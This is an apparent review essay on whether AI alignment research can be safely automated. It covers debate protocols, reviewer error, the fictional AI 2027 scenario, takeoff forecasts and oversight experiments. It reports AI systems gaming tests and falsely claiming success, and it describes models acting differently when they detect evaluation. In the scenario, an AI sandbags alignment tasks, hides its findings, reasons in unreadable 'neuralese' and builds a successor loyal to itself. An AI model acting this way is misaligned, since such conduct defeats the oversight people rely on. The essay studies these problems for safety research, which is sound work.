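Suppose that one of ten parts is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover earns a large reward only by finding an estimate that is badly wrong, which it can't do, so the estimator no longer has to find the flaw to win. If the prover picks a part that is true, the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if it tries the same approach again within that part, the error shrinks to about one point.

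This works only if true arguments are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps of a proof, ρ is 1,000.

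A fragile argument loses even if its conclusion is true. The method therefore errs on the side of rejecting good research, which is safer than accepting bad research but could make the method unattractive to a company in a hurry. Training may also take a lot of compute, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels in the debate. With ten levels, that is about a thousand debates if ρ is 2 and a million if ρ is 4. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get individual questions wrong.

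A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which three of the present authors found and fixed. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest kinds of research to check, yet the error still reached readers.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other gives the location of an alleged error. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge reads about log₂ *s* bits to find the location and three more to check the step. For a million steps, the total is 23 bits.

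If agents did a thousand times as much work, the judge would have to read only 10 more bits. In the formula for the share of work that people check, *c* would fall almost as fast as *a* increased, so reviewers would hardly fall behind. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether it holds when debaters have realistic limits and whether debates between actual language models behave this way.

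### Three kinds of research

The theorems concern questions that have a definite answer and arguments that end in a point a judge can settle, but much research has neither. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between work with a clear score, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work.

Improvements in a model's speed are easy to measure. If an AI system claims to have halved the time a training run takes, anyone with the right hardware can test the claim, and Leike's argument applies almost perfectly.

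In ordinary empirical science, researchers form a hypothesis and run an experiment. A reviewer can repeat the experiment, but that takes computing power. The reviewer also has to decide whether the experiment measured the right thing, which repeating it won't show.

Conceptual work includes deciding what counts as deception, or whether a safety argument for today's models would still hold for much more capable ones. A reviewer has no score to look up and often no experiment to run. They may have to think the whole problem through again, which can take as much effort as the original work.

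Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely if they start with the empirical part. Feedback is better there, so developers could learn whether to trust the AI systems doing the work. Those systems could then help with the conceptual questions. He also sees many ways this could fail, including mistakes in evaluating the work and AI systems that deliberately undermine it.

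Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that empirical work is so easy to separate from judgement (*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). They borrow Leike's distinction between "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, and "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Testing a model for bad behaviour requires judgement even though it looks crisp, because someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, design the situations, interpret what the model did and decide how to present the results. If AI agents make these choices, a person who checks only the final numbers won't have checked the judgements behind them.

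Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can't define exactly what a bus looks like, but they can tell whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. But if people mistakenly believed that a powerful AI system was safe, developers could release it before anyone found the error.

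### Why capabilities research may speed up more

Capabilities research has more ground truth, such as scores on programming tests. Lermen cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems where the best publicly reported score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% in early 2026.

Lermen overstates the case in arguing that models can't fake high performance on such tests. In February 2026, OpenAI said that this benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, after its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Capabilities researchers also have a further check. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* notes that a company can ultimately see whether its AI earns money. Customers will stop paying for a model that scores well but doesn't work.

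Alignment researchers most want to know whether a model will behave badly once it has the chance to do serious harm, but they can't observe this directly. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or measurements of the model's internal activity, and a model may act differently if it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but measurements of its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed that internal signal, bad behaviour increased modestly, so at least some of the model's good behaviour in tests seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

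Capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research with current training methods, which work best when a computer can score each attempt. However, some alignment problems can also be scored, and some capabilities decisions, such as which design to try in the next large model, depend on research taste. Automation could therefore speed up the measurable parts of alignment research without speeding up work on whether those measurements predict safe behaviour.

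### When AI checks AI

Developers could have AI systems review each other's work. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a body of research. If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and they still miss 20%. Out of 1,000 faults, 40 get through in one case and 200 in the other. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is:

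0.04 + 0.16 × φ

Here φ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12%.

Two reviewers are most likely to miss faults independently when they work in different ways, for example if one reads the code and the other repeats the experiment from scratch. Their misses are not independent when both are copies of the same model, or when they are different models that learned from the same data and the same human feedback. Assuming that they miss exactly the same faults is usually too pessimistic, because even copies of one model may notice different things if developers give them different instructions. But if 5% of faults are undetectable to every available reviewer, using more of those reviewers won't catch them.

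The results can also be worse than 20%. If developers train a research system to produce work that its reviewers approve, the system may learn to make mistakes the reviewers don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. A misaligned reviewer could also let faults through on purpose.

Some AI mistakes may be hard for people to spot because people wouldn't make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A careful human reviewer might never think to check the file name.

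Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound results, two independent reviewers will together flag 19%, and people will have to sort out the disagreements.

Overlapping errors also affect how developers combine evidence. Suppose they start with even odds that a new model is safe, and each of ten research papers would double those odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper, even if none of them contains an error. The odds are then only 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the model is unsafe.

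Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, argue that existing forms of debate don't handle this problem well. Debate works best when an argument is a chain of steps and one bad step invalidates it, whereas a safety decision means weighing many uncertain results that may be connected in ways nobody has noticed. Prover-estimator debate lets the estimator describe how the parts of a claim are connected, but the computation required grows so quickly that each claim can have only a few parts.

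### A chain of ten generations

Automated alignment research would also have to work repeatedly. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first confirm that one generation of AI agents isn't scheming. Those agents then help show that the next generation isn't scheming, and so on. The hope is that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the existing agents can manage the next step.

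Suppose each generation passes on good aims with probability 0.95. Over ten generations, the chance that every step succeeds is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For a 95% chance of getting through all ten, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't make success at the next more likely. This may be too pessimistic, because shared causes of failure can make a chain safer, even though they make a pair of reviewers less useful. If every generation uses the same method, and the 5% doubt is about whether that method works at all, the first success is good evidence that the rest will succeed too. In the extreme case, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time.

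The calculation could also overestimate the chance of success, because a method that works on early generations may fail on later ones. For example, a more capable system might learn to manipulate its own training, and safety evidence that had ruled this out would suddenly no longer be valid. If the chance of success fell by one percentage point per step, from 95% to 86%, the chain would succeed only about 37% of the time.

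Developers might repair some failures. If they caught half of the failed steps and redid them successfully, each step would work 97.5% of the time and the whole chain would work about 78% of the time. They would have to notice each failure before the faulty system starts helping to check its successor.

### Whether to delegate alignment research

Carlsmith argues for delegating alignment research to AI mainly because people may not be able to do enough of it in time. If AI progress speeds up, human researchers working at their current pace would fall behind, and AI systems could supply the missing labour. A company that automates capabilities research but not alignment research could end up with fewer safeguards than one that automates both, even if some of the automated safety work is wrong.

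People already rely on tools whose output they don't inspect. Chan and colleagues mention programming languages that let developers write complex software without writing low-level machine instructions. The compilers that translate this code rarely make mistakes, although their bugs can be subtle. But a compiler's task is much more exactly defined than an alignment researcher's, and programmers see the results every day.

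Lermen objects that automated oversight requires a reliable, aligned AI overseer, which is one of the things alignment research is trying to produce. This circularity is less serious if developers can use an older, weaker model that they have good reason to trust. But the weaker the overseer is, the more this approach depends on research being easier to check than to do.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains errors, but argue that errors in AI research will be harder to find. They haven't measured this, though they cite company figures showing that AI errors are common. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily today, so these figures support the need to check AI work more strongly than the claim that people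 can't check it.

One possible solution is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers would still need a way to tell whether the skill had carried over. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict their results.

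One proposal is to run experiments on research problems that people have already solved but that the agents haven't seen. Non-experts would work with the agents to look for the known answer, while experimenters compared different methods of review. In another proposed experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. Both experiments would show how much reviewers miss when someone else knows the answer, but they would provide less evidence about research that no human expert could have done.

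## AI 2027 and other scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional history of one AI company from mid-2025 onwards. It describes who would stop checking, when, and why, details that a general argument about lost oversight leaves open. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. They published the story in April 2025, and the first year and a half it covers has now passed.

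In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain competes with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain hopes to stay ahead by concentrating on AI that speeds up AI research. The scenario's title is slightly misleading as a forecast. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

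OpenBrain builds a series of models, and people's part in the research shrinks with each one:

| Model and date | Copies and speed | Progress multiplier | What human researchers do | Who checks the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | No figures given | 1.5, later 2 | Break work into small pieces and manage it closely | Human staff |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | Thousands of copies by March, no speed given | 3 | Each manages a team of AI agents | Human staff |
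| Agent-3, March to June 2027 | 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, then 250,000 | 4, then 10 | Supply research taste and try to keep up | Agent-2 and other weaker models, with people reading a small part |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 50 | Barely follow the work | Agent-3, which reports to people |

The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 counts as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in the scenario. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about 5 times faster.

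OpenBrain's staff train Agent-1 on a document of goals and rules called the Spec. They can test whether the model's behaviour fits the Spec, but they can't look inside the model to see whether it has really adopted those goals, and they never solve this problem.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste is only about as good as that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. OpenBrain trains it continuously and updates it every day, so by the time a safety test is done, the company has already replaced the version it tested. In February 2027, China steals a copy, which shortens OpenBrain's lead and later makes every delay look riskier.

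In AI 2027, Agent-3 writes code better than any person. Its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each running at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times faster because experiments and research taste limit it. By June, research goes ten times faster. Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer usefully contribute, and the best researchers work in shifts to keep up. When they propose an idea, they often learn that the agents tested and rejected it weeks ago. Research would still slow by half without people.

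In AI 2027, human review has already fallen far behind Agent-3. People need several days to double-check what it does in one day. In January, about 200 OpenBrain researchers knew what the company's best model could do. If those 200 did nothing but check the work of 200,000 copies, and each needed three days to check one copy's daily work, they would get through one part in 3,000. AI 2027 doesn't include this calculation, but it also concludes that people can monitor only a small minority of what Agent-3 produces.

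In the AI 2027 scenario, a single copy of the AI system Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies together make about a year of algorithmic progress every week. The researchers at OpenBrain, the fictional company that runs Agent-4, now have roughly the role of a board of directors. They hear about the work and approve it, but they don't do it.

### When an older AI checks a newer one

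In "AI 2027", the fictional company OpenBrain first hands checking over to an AI to save time. Agent-2 reads what Agent-3 produces and passes anything suspicious to people, which keeps their workload manageable, but Agent-2 is less capable than the Agent-3 system it now supervises.

The safety team has several ways to make up for this. It can give Agent-3 the same task twice, wiping its memory in between, and look for differences in the answers. It can stage situations in which the model seems to be unwatched. It also trains probes to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Agent-3 fabricates data less often as training goes on, but even with these methods, the team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

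AI 2027 tells the reader that Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone. It is honest about things its training could check, such as well-defined machine-learning tasks, but elsewhere it tends to produce whatever looks good to OpenBrain. The safety team's tests can't rule out plotting, but most people with access to the model believe it has adopted the Spec, and OpenBrain uses it to help align Agent-4.

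The checking fails at that point. Agent-3 tries to make Agent-4 follow the Spec but can't, for the same reasons the human staff couldn't. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and nobody wants to give up much performance for safety. The two are also likely to miss the same problems, because Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 before getting much more training. By the end of that training, Agent-4 has its own goals, which include continuing its research and gaining influence, and it intends to build a successor that serves them.

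Much of the scenario depends on a technical change that OpenBrain makes in March 2027. Today's models mostly reason by writing text, which people can read, and each token carries about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which can carry more than a thousand times as much. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". People can't read Agent-3's neuralese, and Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's.

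AI 2027 says that no leading company was using this method in its best models at the time of writing, because it made training less efficient. It expects the tradeoff to favor the method by April 2027. If AI systems still reason in mostly honest English when they take over AI research, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and AI 2027 says its story would then be more optimistic in important ways. The scenario is therefore weaker evidence about a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable.

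### Two votes apart

In the story, OpenBrain catches Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to it, which suggests that it had been deliberately doing them badly. The probes also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, but they are known to raise false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about these subjects when it does alignment research.

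In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. By then Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity, and its rival DeepCent is two months behind. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to carry on in the "race" ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would change the decision.

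In AI 2027, if the committee carries on, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. It hides this easily, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research on making it follow the Spec. When people ask questions, Agent-4 tells them the work is too complicated to explain, which is only partly true. Agent-5 is more capable than Agents 3 and 4 and cheaper to run, so paying for the older models is hard to justify, and Agent-2 ends up doing most of the monitoring. People can still read all the code but no longer understand it. By 2028 they approve almost everything the AI recommends, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

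If the committee chooses to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the internal workings of AI models and had hidden the results. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and develops a model called Safer-1 that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see when it starts to plot. It is also slower, multiplying the pace of AI research by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

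The slowdown ending illustrates the view that people can keep control by waiting. The slowdown works because humans can still understand Agent-4's discoveries, though with difficulty, and because OpenBrain has an older model to go back to. Either might no longer be true a few model generations later.

*AI 2027* doesn't recommend this ending, which depends on luck. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland recalls that he and his coauthors tried to write a version in which a pause of two or three months wasn't enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't make it seem realistic because the rivalry between countries left too little time.

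In both endings of AI 2027, OpenBrain has a warning and must choose whether to act on it, so the failure lies in the decision rather than the monitoring. This could be too hopeful. AI 2027 says it is very plausible that a real company would never catch a system like Agent-4.

### Coherence and likelihood

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is internally consistent. Critics of the argument that humans could lose oversight of AI sometimes ask why a company would keep using a system it couldn't check. *AI 2027* offers an answer that doesn't assume anyone is foolish. OpenBrain continues because each step saves time, the evidence of danger is never conclusive, and a rival is close behind. The scenario also shows where people could have chosen differently. For example, OpenBrain could have kept its models' reasoning readable, or refused to let Agent-3 help train a successor before anyone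 had confirmed that Agent-3 was aligned.

A scenario can't show how likely its sequence of events is. Each added detail makes it more vivid but less probable. If a scenario needs five things to happen and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 17% chance. Lifland told Filan that the authors gave the goals AI develops in their scenario a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

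Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this, as Lifland also pointed out. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will leave it out, although it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. Lifland thinks AI 2027 may have included too few strange events.

The low probability of the exact story is also weak evidence that losing control is unlikely, because people could lose control without neuralese, without a theft by China, or in a different decade. To judge how likely that is, a reader needs reasons to believe the individual steps.

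Some of those reasons are supposed to come from five research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn it from a good story into a contribution backed by research. Lifland gives a more modest account, in which the work on computing power came early and directly shaped the story, but the forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later and mainly explained what the authors already thought. Changing the story's pace would have meant rewriting much of it. Those two forecasts therefore don't provide an independent check on the scenario's dates.

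### The takeoff forecast

Takeoff here means the period from the first AI system that can do all of a company's coding to one that far exceeds people at everything. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates that it takes about a year, assuming the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and nobody adds computing power for training.

| Milestone | Definition | Median date | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only |
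|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding of the company's best engineer 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, on 5% of its computing power | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of no time at all, otherwise 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all AI research, including choosing experiments | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
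| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best human professional by a similar margin at every kind of intellectual work | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divide by the multiplier. Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at a multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. Because the multiplier rises along the way, the median time in the simulation is 0.3 years, or between three and four months.

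The figure of 19 years comes from a short calculation. The authors assume that it takes about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI equal to OpenBrain's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. The total has then grown by a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent researcher is two more steps of that size away, and the authors assume that each step requires the total to grow by the same factor:

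15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The 5 years is a guess, and they give an 80% chance that the true figure is between 1 and 25. Squaring the factor increases the uncertainty, so their 80% range for this stage is about 2 to 380 years of human research.

AI 2027 reaches the first multiplier, 5, by listing ways in which unlimited coding labour would help. Coding would be about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments. The company could move its chips quickly to the most promising project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2) and waste less computing power on bugs (1.2 to 2). More elaborate experiments would raise the total slightly, and the agents' similarity to one another would lower it slightly. The product is 5.8, which AI 2027 rounds down to 5.

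The same method gives a speedup of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 treats this as too high and uses surveys instead. One calculation starts with researchers who work 30 times faster but have no extra chips. A poll of six AI safety researchers suggested that people with a tenth of their computing power would work at about 60% of their normal pace. AI 2027 lowers this to 40% for work at leading companies and extends it to a thirtieth of the computing power, which gives 22%. Thirty times 22% is about 7. The calculation then multiplies this by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and roughly halves the result because copies of one model share the same weaknesses, which gives 26. A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gives 24 after adjustments.

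The agreement between 26 and 24 is less reassuring than it looks, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends. The later multipliers also rely on these eight people's estimates. They estimated that a company whose researchers all had the best research taste would progress 3.25 times faster than one whose researchers all had median taste. Two such steps give a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, AI 2027 multiplies by a further 8.

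AI 2027 openly acknowledges that the evidence for its forecast is weak. Its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Since December 2025, it has also carried a warning that the forecast depends heavily on intuitive judgement.

### Disputes over speed

Some critics object that Amdahl's law rules out such large multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also make research more productive by choosing better experiments. If people still have to run experiments at their old pace but learn three times as much from each one, progress triples.

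This is a good answer to the claim that *h*, the share of work still done at human speed, sets a strict ceiling on progress. Fewer but better experiments would give reviewers fewer results to check. But reviewers would depend on the AI's judgement about which experiments were worth running, and that judgement is much harder to check than code.

A disagreement about *r*, the returns to research effort, makes a larger difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an *r* of about 4, while Davidson's estimate was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. The gap comes partly from how they measure improvements in software. Davidson mainly looks at how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to consider how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new system, and they think that sometimes no amount may be enough.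 By analogy, they argue that no amount of study would let a human chess champion match the best chess programs. They may be right that the usual measure misses something, but the alternative is hard to measure, so an *r* of 4 rests mostly on their judgement.

The researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI research would be automated first. They argue that it requires a broad set of abilities, so AI may automate much ordinary work earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own research, can easily collect data on it, and have so far had the most success with coding.

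The date of the first milestone has drawn separate criticism. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, coding tasks that take a skilled person years.

A blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. One of its main concerns is the assumption that the doublings speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take:

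4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After 40 months the time horizon is infinite, whether it started at one minute or one day. The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and little on the evidence about current systems. An infinite horizon is a coherent idea, since a system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite limit. But a few years of data can't show whether the doublings speed up in this way.

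AI Futures Project responded to the critique and has revised the forecast several times. Lifland lengthened his timelines noticeably in May 2025, and a July update moved the median back by 1.5 years. In December, the project replaced a graph in the scenario because it had generated the main curve incorrectly. That month it also released *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new model of both timelines and takeoff, which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. A significant part of the change comes from smaller expected speed-ups before coding is fully automated, so the project has accepted some of the criticism on this point.

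### How the story compares with events

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, covering the years up to 2026. *AI 2027* says that he got many things wrong but correctly foresaw models that reason step by step, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This is a respectable record, though Kokotajlo co-wrote the report that assesses it.

AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the score of over 85% that Lermen cites dates from early 2026. Its prediction about research speed looks closer. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and about 2 by the end of the year, when Agent-1 has improved. METR found in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this figure compares two years, whereas the scenario's figures compare research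 with and without AI.

The largest gap is in the length of tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months and suggests that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. The scenario's forecast for March 2027 was tasks that take a person years. Going from METR's 16 hours in spring 2026 to 2,048 hours, or about one working year, would take seven doublings. At four months each, AI would reach that length in the second half of 2028, or later at 80% reliability. The 16 hours is a lower bound, so the date could be earlier.

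A delay of one or more years wouldn't remove the problem with Agent-3 and Agent-4, which comes from a gap in ability and from reasoning that nobody can read. A delay would matter more for the committee's vote, which takes place while years of progress happen in weeks. With more time, members could collect better evidence before deciding.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three ways in which AI development could go, without giving dates or probabilities. They differ mainly in how much people still decide.

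In the first scenario, progress stalls. More data and computing power may not be able to produce good research judgement, or chips and electricity may run short. Today's systems would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic thinks this scenario is unlikely and includes it for completeness.

In the second scenario, AI does most of the development work, but people still choose the direction of research and judge the results. Anthropic thinks current trends are leading to this scenario. It expects 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and it says human code review has already become a bottleneck in its own work.

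Suppose again that people need 0.2 days to check a day of agent work, and that they do nothing else. By the formula for the share of work checked, they could check just over half of the agents' work in the first future. In the second, they could check about 5% if 100 people do the work of 10,000, and 0.5% if they do the work of 100,000. Unless checking becomes much quicker, people in Anthropic's second future would be judging a selection of results, which somebody or something would have to choose. Anthropic expects people and AI to build the tools for this together.

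The third future is full recursive self-improvement, at a pace set by the supply of computing power. People would move most of their effort to overseeing and verifying the work of what Anthropic calls a "virtual lab". They would spend more of their time than ever checking research that they hadn't chosen or carried out and might not understand.

*AI 2027* moves from the second future to the third in about three months. In June 2027, the best human researchers still guide the work, and by September they can barely follow it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the change would be this quick or that it would end badly. AI systems might be aligned well enough to find safety methods that people have missed, and wise enough to stop if they found none. Or the occasional misalignment in today's models could grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may be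 unable to build the tools they need to tell which of these is happening. OpenBrain has this problem in April 2027, when Agent-3's behaviour is equally consistent with having adopted the Spec and with waiting for a chance to act against it.

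## Experiments with weaker judges and stronger models

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to judge Agent-4, but Agent-3 isn't capable enough to do so. Nobody can test this situation yet, because no AI system surpasses every human expert at research. Researchers instead create a smaller gap between the judge and the AI systems it judges. They choose questions with known answers, hide those answers from a judge that has less information or ability than the systems, and count how often it decides correctly.

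A judge who scores 70% with AI help might have scored 70% without it, so most experiments also measure the judge alone. Many add a comparison called consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Experimenters usually make the AI defend the wrong answer half the time. This imitates a bad case of ordinary training from human feedback, where people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

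### Help from AI-written critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise answers and showed its criticisms to the people rating those answers. With this help, raters found more flaws of every severity in about the same time, with the largest increase in minor flaws. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

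OpenAI later applied the idea to code with CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared its critiques with human ones on code that contained real AI errors. Evaluators preferred the AI critiques in 63% of cases, and the AI critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

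People can benefit from an assistant they know is unreliable. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could question such a chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people without it. The experiment used a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts, so researchers can use the experts' answers to check whether the non-experts succeeded.

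### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

A weak supervisor could also write training examples for a stronger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, including the incorrect labels, and the strong models sometimes became more accurate than their teachers. Researchers express such gains as a share of the gap between the weak teacher's score and the score the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a strong model that scores 70% after training on the weak teacher's labels has recovered half the gap.

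*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues from theory that the teacher must be fairly accurate and its confidence must match how often it is right. It also argues that training the student for too long makes it fit the teacher's mistakes. Developers would normally decide when to stop by testing the student on questions with known answers, but the research that people most need help supervising has no such questions.

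### Debate about a hidden text

The best-known success for debate comes from a reading test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AI debaters were given a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. The judges couldn't read the story. They saw three rounds of argument, at most 900 words in all, and a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text.

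| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Earlier work found that people who could read the stories scored 89% on hard questions of this kind, so debate made up for most of the disadvantage of not reading them. Khan and colleagues also selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, without checking whether they were true. This made judges of debates more accurate, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer, but it made judges less accurate in consultancy.

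Earlier experiments on the same dataset had gone less well. Short debates between people didn't significantly help judges, and a later study got good results with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

Verified quotations are very useful to a judge who can't see the story. Some of the improvement may therefore come from debaters finding evidence, rather than from debate helping people follow reasoning beyond their ability. Research reviewers, by contrast, often have all the code and data but don't know where the mistake is.

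### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and the judges were that same model and three less capable ones. On some tasks only the debaters could read an article, while on others debaters and judges had the same information.

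Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, though it did no better than giving the judge the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the advantage was small or absent.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, which is closer to what an automated researcher would do. Consultants, arguing alone, convinced the judge as often when they chose the wrong answer as when they chose the right one. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. If developers used the verdicts for training, debate would be less likely than consultancy to reinforce a model's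 mistakes.

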